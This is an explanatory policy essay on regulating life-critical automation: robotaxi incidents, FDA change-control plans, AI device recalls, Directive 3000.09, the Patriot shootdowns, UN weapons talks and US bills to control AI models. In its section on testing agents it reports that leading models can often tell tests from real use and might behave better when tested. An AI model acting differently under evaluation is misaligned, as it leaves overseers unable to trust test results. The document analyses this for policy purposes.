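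Crash reports also miss dangerous behaviour that happens not to hurt anyone. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 cases on its bus cameras of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Some occurred after an update meant to fix the problem, and Waymo recalled its software in December. A regulator should be able to collect reports from sources the operator doesn't control, such as bus drivers, fire crews and hospitals, as well as from the operator.

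The regulator should also decide in advance what will trigger a suspension, because officials who decide after an accident will be under pressure from both the company and the public. Suppose a fleet normally has two serious crashes a month, and a faulty update raises that to six. The table shows how different triggers would work.

| Serious crashes in a month that trigger a suspension | Needless suspension of a normal fleet | Average time to catch the faulty update |
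|---|---|---|
| 4 | About every 7 months | 1.2 months |
| 5 | About every 19 months | 1.4 months |
| 6 | About every 5 years | 1.8 months |

Raising the suspension trigger from four crashes to six lets a faulty update cause two or three more serious crashes on average. But a four-crash trigger would repeatedly suspend a sound fleet, sending its passengers back to human drivers. If the fleet is safer than human drivers by as much as Waymo's appears to be, those suspensions could easily lead to more people being injured than the six-crash trigger would.

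Statistical triggers don't work for a fleet of 105 vehicles, which may go years without a serious crash. Small fleets need triggers based on single events that reveal a fault shared by every vehicle. After the Cruise crash, nobody had to calculate a rate, because a car that drives off with a person underneath it will do the same in the next such collision. Less serious events can justify a quick repair instead of a suspension. In July, for example, Zoox recalled its software after one vehicle struggled in heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

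### Approving changes in advance

Quick updates help makers fix faults, but each one also produces a version of the system that the regulator hasn't examined. Requiring a new application for every change would leave known faults in place while makers waited for approval. Without any such requirement, a company could get a cautious version approved and then replace it with a less cautious one.

The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker asks permission for future changes along with the original device. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices in August 2025. The process works as follows:

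1. The maker lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software on more patients. They must keep the device within its intended use.
2. For each change it writes a protocol that specifies the data it will use, how it will retrain the software, what tests the new version must pass and how it will deliver the update.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.
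4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application and authorises it with the device.
5. When the maker later makes a listed change, it runs the agreed tests and records the results. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without a new application and inform users as the plan requires.
6. If the new version fails, the maker can't release it under the plan. A significant change that isn't on the list needs a new FDA review.

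The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the change to a device with premarket approval must be consistent with the plan, and that the device must remain safe and effective.

For a defibrillator whose software learned to classify heart rhythms from recordings, the plan might allow the maker to retrain the software on recordings from more hospitals, provided the new version still meets the American Heart Association's accuracy standard. A version that shocks a rhythm the old one left alone would need a new review. Removing the shock button should also require a new review, even if the software stayed the same, because it would move the decision to shock from the bystander to the machine.

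A plan can still let a device get worse in small steps. If each version may be one percentage point less sensitive than the one before, ten updates could lower a device's sensitivity from 95% to 85% without breaking the rule. The plan should therefore compare every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed. A maker could also get a version approved by luck if it tries enough times. If a version that is no better has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a maker that tries 20 such versions has a 64% chance that at least one passes. Requiring fresh test data for each attempt, or limiting the number of attempts, would reduce the problem.

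Few makers use these plans so far. A consultancy that helps companies through FDA review counted 86 AI devices authorised between April and June 2026, and found such a plan mentioned for 12 of them (Shrestha, 2026, *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*). The plans could save considerable time, because a maker with an approved plan can skip the wait for review for each listed update. Ordinary 510(k) applications in that group took a median of 170.5 days, and the special kind that makers use for changes to their own devices took 29.

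The plans suit medical software better than driverless cars, because makers can test a new version of medical software on stored scans or heart recordings. Testing on stored data works poorly for driving. NHTSA requires Zoox to disclose its major software releases but doesn't approve a test for each one. An approach between these two might work for cars. A new version would have to pass agreed simulations and then run on a small part of the fleet for a set distance before the other cars receive it.

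### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recalls give some idea of how often medical AI goes wrong after authorisation. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them (about 6%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices that had not undergone clinical validation.

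John Lin and colleagues reported similar figures in 2025 for 691 devices cleared by mid-2023. Makers had recalled 40 of them a total of 113 times, mostly because of software problems. The FDA had received 489 adverse event reports, covering 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Public summaries reported randomised trial results for only six of the devices.

The number of early recalls suggests that testing on patients before the devices went on sale would have caught some of the faults. The figure exaggerates a little how early recalls tend to come, because many of the devices had not been on sale long enough to have a late one. A recall also doesn't mean that a patient was injured, and most of these devices advise a doctor instead of acting alone.

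The low number of recorded injuries offers limited reassurance, because a medical AI's errors can be harder to notice than a car crash, which leaves wreckage and a police report. If software misses a tumour on a scan, the patient may not find out for a year or more, and the doctor who finds the tumour may never learn that software read the earlier scan. Medical AI therefore needs deliberate follow-up, such as checking a sample of its decisions against what later happened to the patients. Congress has ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices in use.

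### The road as a laboratory

Europe requires type approval for driverless cars, but even there much of the learning takes place after the cars are on the road. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) examines the 2022 EU regulation that governs this approval and argues that officials can't fully inspect or verify an automated driving system in a laboratory, partly because its behaviour emerges from encounters with other people on open roads. The regulation responds by restricting where the cars may drive, testing the whole system in chosen scenarios instead of examining each part, and relying on road tests and on surveillance after the cars go on sale.

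Eriksson argues that the third response removes the boundary between testing a car and using it. In his view, approval never settles whether the car is safe, and regulators and makers keep adjusting the rules and the technology afterwards. He concludes that the public have become subjects of a "continuously extended laboratory". If he is right, the objection that pedestrians never consented to test cars also applies to approved cars.

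This description is accurate, but cars can't be fully tested before deployment. Suppose a fault occurs once in 50 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than two years to encounter it. Waymo drove about that far between April and June this year, so a fleet of its size would encounter the fault roughly every three months. Scenario tests could miss it too, so a regulator who refuses to learn from monitored use will either never approve the car or approve it without knowing about the fault.

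If some experiment on the public is unavoidable, it can still be conducted well or badly. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel has proposed conditions for testing new technologies on society. There should be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, the trial should begin small, and someone should monitor it and be able to stop it. He also wants a democratically legitimate body to approve the trial, which is the nearest substitute for consent when people can't individually refuse.

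Europe's approval procedure meets some of these conditions, since it limits where the cars may operate and lets authorities withdraw approval. Monitoring is its weak point. Antonio Avenoso, who runs the road safety group ETSC, says in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* (Avenoso, 2026) that cars are changing profoundly without a matching change in how Europe monitors their safety. He was writing about assisted driving, but his complaint applies to full automation too. Without better monitoring, European pedestrians bear the risks of an experiment whose results regulators may never learn. In the United States, no federal body approved Waymo's driving in advance, but anyone can download the crash reports.

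## Weapons and general-purpose AI agents

The US Defense Department requires a special review of some autonomous weapons before use, but won't say which ones it has reviewed. Its reviewers consider human judgement more directly than those at the FAA or the FDA do, and they start earlier, but the officials who grant permission belong to the department that wants the weapons. General-purpose AI agents are programs that can attempt almost any task a user describes. Reviewers can't test them the way they can test a weapon, against the targets its designers had in mind, because nobody can list everything people will ask an agent to do.

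### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon that an operator watches and can stop still counts as autonomous, because it can engage targets without the operator's confirmation. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. All tanks of a given model would be too broad a category to count as a selected target.

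Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, when it becomes available for operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second.

| Subject | What they verify before development | What they verify before fielding |
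|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls and its operators' training allow this |
| Limits | The weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or ask the operator | Monitoring is in place to spot changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
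| Testing | There are plans for realistic tests, including enemy interference | The tests have assessed reliability, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have done a full review |

The early review is an advantage over civilian practice. A regulator who first sees a nearly finished product is under pressure to approve it because the maker has already spent the money. The directive also requires a new review if the weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Road safety has no close equivalent to countermeasures, because pedestrians don't try to fool a car's software.

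The standard is vague. The directive calls for designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but it gives no number and doesn't identify who decides what is acceptable. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined either. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns. The directive was meant only to make senior officials consider each autonomous weapon that might kill people, not to settle whether machines should be allowed to kill.

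Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed drones, as long as an operator supervises them and they fire only at "materiel", meaning equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment

The exemption for bases and crewed vehicles covers attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and ordinary purchasing approval. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

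### Ship defences and the Patriot deaths

Navies automated their missile defences early because crews could not react fast enough. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 kilometres, roughly the distance at which a ship's gun can hit it, in five seconds. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find, track and fire at such a missile by itself once the crew switch it to automatic. In 2023 the deputy defense secretary named Phalanx and the missile-carrying Aegis destroyers as examples of autonomy the military had used for decades, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

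The sea also suits automation because few civilians are nearby, an incoming missile looks unlike most other things, and the gun protects the crew who switch it on. The US Army's Patriot missile batteries had a harder task during the 2003 invasion of Iraq because they had to distinguish enemy missiles from the many allied aircraft in the sky.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The operators fired, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

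British investigators found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. That is far longer than anyone had in the Tempe crash and, in principle, long enough for a veto. But the Tornado's identification signal hadn't registered, the battery lacked proper communications with other units, and the army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The system's criteria for recognising anti-radar missiles were also too broad for a war in Iraq. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

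In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, pointed to the large number of friendly flights. Allied aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq had made only nine ballistic missile attacks. If the batteries had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, they would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and nearly a third of their alarms would have been wrong. With 900 missile attacks and the same 41,000 flights, fewer than one alarm in 200 would have been wrong. Approval of a missile defence therefore means little unless it specifies how many friendly aircraft and enemy missiles the system is expected to face.

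This makes the exemption for defensive weapons look less safe. It seems to cover a supervised battery that protects a base from fast attacks, and an aircraft counts as equipment even with a pilot inside. The Pentagon could therefore field a modern successor to the weapon that killed three allied airmen without the senior review. Some exemption is reasonable because slow approval of a missile defence leaves the people on the base exposed. But a battery beside a busy air corridor poses very different risks from a gun on a ship in open water, and the case for skipping the review is strong only for the gun.

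### The order to rewrite the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, so the Pentagon may since have replaced the 2023 rules. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing, but also for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

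Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that month to ask how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. He doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis, and warned that an enemy might trick hastily fielded systems into doing so. His worry is reasonable, since the Patriot deaths happened without anyone trying to fool the system.

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the existing review process into law. As Liang describes it, the bill would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise and stop them, and to record how they selected targets. It would also require the Pentagon to keep a register of failures and near misses, and would bar AI from ever making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer,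 Liang thought it uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate text. The Senate bill would also assign testing duties to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

A law would give the review some democratic backing, which it now lacks. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Since the 2023 revision, officials have refused to tell DefenseScoop whether any weapon has gone through the review. Nguyen and Horowitz, assessing the June memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that the memorandum leaves accountability with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators.

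Directive 3000.09 therefore requires pre-approval but not public sign-off. The Pentagon has a stronger reason for secrecy than Tesla or RDW, because publishing how often a weapon misidentifies targets would help an enemy defeat it. But that doesn't explain why it can't publish how many weapons it has reviewed, how many it has refused, or what error rate it considers acceptable.

### Whether any approval could be enough

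Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, argued in 2013 that it may be wrong in itself to let machines choose whom to kill. On this view, killing is justified only if a person has considered the victim's life and can answer for ending it. A machine can do neither, so no level of accuracy would justify approving it.

This objection is hard to state in a way that rules out only autonomous weapons. A soldier who fires an artillery shell at a map reference doesn't consider the people there as individuals either. Opponents of autonomous weapons answer that a person at least chose that target at that moment. But a commander who sends out a weapon to destroy any tank within one valley for the next hour has also made a choice. The disagreement is about how specific an advance decision must be to count as a human decision to kill. An order covering one valley for an hour seems close to ordinary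 command, but one covering a whole country for a month does not.

On the other side, the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that accurate machines could spare civilians, because a robot feels no fear or anger and could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. Human judgement has a poor record. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as if to attack. A fully automatic ship might still have fired, but the case shows that a person in control can make things worse.

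If Arkin is right about a particular weapon, banning it absolutely on principle would lead to some civilian deaths. But evidence for his claim is very hard to collect. Engineers can use thousands of images to test whether a system can tell a tank from a lorry, but telling a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or from a fighter trying to surrender, depends on context that changes with every war. The enemy also has a strong incentive to blur the difference.

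A lower error rate might not lower the death toll. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 human-controlled strikes and kills one civilian for every five. If autonomous weapons halve that rate but are so cheap that the army carries out 3,000 strikes, civilian deaths rise from 200 to 300. Driverless cars could also cause more deaths if they attract extra journeys, but a bus passenger who switches to a robotaxi benefits from the ride.

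In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a compromise that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and limit the rest by target, place and time. This would permit most missile defences while respecting the strongest part of the moral objection. The Pentagon's exemptions already treat equipment differently from people, so its position is closer to the Red Cross's than the public argument suggests. However, a weapon aimed at equipment can still kill the people inside it, as happened to the Tornado's crew.

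### The UN conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. They still have no agreed definition of the term (Congressional Research Service, 2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Before November's review conference in Geneva, seven countries proposed starting them: Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

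ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the UN conference on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a binding commitment to American and Russian opposition. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement, while campaigners called it a watered-down mandate.

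Countries that want a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate one by majority vote. They have a majority, since the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 in 2024 to hold further talks on these weapons. The countries most likely to build the weapons would probably not sign. The treaty could still create a stigma against the weapons, as the 1997 ban on landmines did, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to inspect an American or Russian weapon before use, and each government will approve its own weapons for at least the next two years.

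### When the weapon is software

Jamming is now a stronger reason than reaction time for removing the human from many weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the American security think tank CSIS, estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Most depend on a radio link to a pilot and become useless if the enemy jams it. Without that link, nobody can confirm or veto an attack, even if there is plenty of time to decide. The paper calls Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous", but also says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do the whole job alone.

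CSIS thinks Directive 3000.09 focuses too much on the drone. Software that combines intelligence, picks targets and assigns drones to them can decide to kill before any drone takes off. CSIS would therefore count any agent that can select and engage targets as a weapon, even if it is only a program on a command network. Just Security argues for a smaller update to the definitions, because people already use the existing terms interchangeably. CSIS's change would close a gap, since an army could otherwise review the drone thoroughly and never review the program that chose its target.

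That program could be built on the same AI model that answers schoolchildren's questions. In early 2026 Anthropic refused contract changes removing its safeguards against the use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang reports that the Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. The June memorandum then required that no supplier be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or alter it without government approval. It also directed agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

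The government has a point, because voters never chose Anthropic to decide how their army fights. But the company's terms had placed an outside limit on the Pentagon. Without that limit, the main check on such a weapon before use is a review that the Pentagon conducts in secret and can waive.

### Approving the model or approving the use

A defibrillator performs one task, and Doctronic's chatbot works from a list of about 190 drugs, while a general-purpose agent might book a flight in the morning and advise on a drug dose in the afternoon without its developer having planned for either. A regulator can't set operating limits or ask for a safety case without knowing what the system is supposed to do. Developers also update their models often, and a customer can change what an agent can do by connecting it to new tools, even if the model stays the same.

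One response is to approve the model before release. This suits dangers that exist wherever the model is used, such as an ability to help someone make a biological weapon. It is also the last practical chance to stop a model whose developer plans to publish the underlying files, because nobody can recall the copies. But a model that passes may still perform badly at a particular job, such as dispatching ambulances.

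Regulators can instead approve each life-critical use separately. They can then compare the agent with the people who do the job now, set a threshold and name the conditions. UpDoc's clearance for a narrow set of actions works this way. But approval covers only the uses somebody applies for. A patient can ask an ordinary chatbot how much insulin to inject, and no regulator will have reviewed the answer.

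Aviation handles a similar problem by doing both. An aircraft engine gets its own type certificate, and the maker of an aircraft must still show that the engine works safely once installed. In the same way, one body could test the model for dangers common to all its uses, and the specialist regulator could test the finished product. The first body could check whether the model can design pathogens, for example, and leave a medical regulator to judge whether a product built on it chooses good insulin doses.

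The number of reviews depends largely on how often models are updated. If ten models each did 50 life-critical jobs and changed every month, a regulator who examined every combination would face 6,000 reviews a year. If each job used one fixed version for a year, there would be 50 reviews of uses and 120 of model versions. Anyone using an agent for life-critical work should therefore have to keep the approved version until a new one passes, even if the developer has released a better one to everyone else. Urgent repairs should be an exception, and the FDA's plans for approving changes in advance are a sensible template for handling them.

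Agents are at least easy to test in bulk. If 10,000 copies each spent 45 days on ten-minute tasks, they would complete about 65 million. If none of those tasks failed, the result would support a failure rate below about one in 22 million on similar tasks. Driverless cars can't be tested on that scale on real roads. But somebody has to know the right answer to every task, and real users will ask for things the testers didn't think of. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish tests from real use, so an agent, unlike a defibrillator, might behave better because it is being tested.

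### American proposals to control models

The American proposals of 2026 mostly concern models rather than their uses. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the terms. Developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and a company could challenge a blocking decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators hadn't settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests, and had published no text by 14 September.

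Ted Cruz, one of the three senators leading the talks, described the subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A bill with that aim would do little about an agent that gives patients the wrong dose without anyone noticing. It would address dangers from the model itself and leave life-critical uses to whichever regulator, if any, already covers them.

Another bill would create an AI Safety Board with access to models for 45 days before release. The FDA usually takes much longer to clear an AI device. Forty-five days might be enough to look for known dangerous abilities, but not to find out how people will rely on the model. Access would also amount to pre-approval only if someone could block the release.

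The Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), a bill in the House, uses permits. When officials are undecided or short of staff, a developer who needs a permit must wait, while one who faces only a power to block can go ahead. Permits are therefore safer if a bad release would be irreversible, but they cause more unnecessary delay if most models are harmless.

Anthropic's own draft put the burden of proof on the government. After Politico published it in October, The Next Web reported that officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That is difficult to show for a model nobody has used yet. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite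 it.

A company that would have to obey the law has an interest in a high bar for blocking its products. There is also a reasonable argument for a high bar. An agency that can block any model on suspicion could protect favoured companies or punish critics, and a court hearing guards against that. But the word "imminent" sets the bar higher than this purpose requires, because a judge could review a decision just as well if the test were a substantial risk of mass casualties.

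### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of the big AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to machines. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) and think that in many cases it should. She cited a February interview with *The New York Times* in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured giving AI control where lives and safety are at stake, though he thought society would need time to adapt. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

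Anthropic's rivals disagreed, without naming the company. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to keep control of the future. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said the reporting had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and having it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building much the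 same products. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's February remark is defensible when applied to tasks, and regulators have already accepted roughly the same thing for airbags and implanted defibrillators. People who agree with him often cite self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive less once the evidence shows that the cars are safer. That argument depends on already having the evidence. Waymo's record comes from hundreds of millions of miles of one activity, and no general-purpose agent has a comparable record in emergency medicine or dispatch. Regulators can infer little from an agent's success in mathematics or programming about how often it will send an ambulance to the wrong address.

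His distinction is also harder to apply than it sounds, because a task done often enough can become a policy. An agent that dispatches ambulances completes one task each time it sends a crew. But when two patients need the last ambulance, the agent has to rank them, and across a city that ranking determines whose life comes first. If the city council has debated the ranking and can change it, the agent is carrying out a public decision. But if the agent works out its own ranking and nobody can state what it is, it has begun to govern, even though each call still looks like a task.
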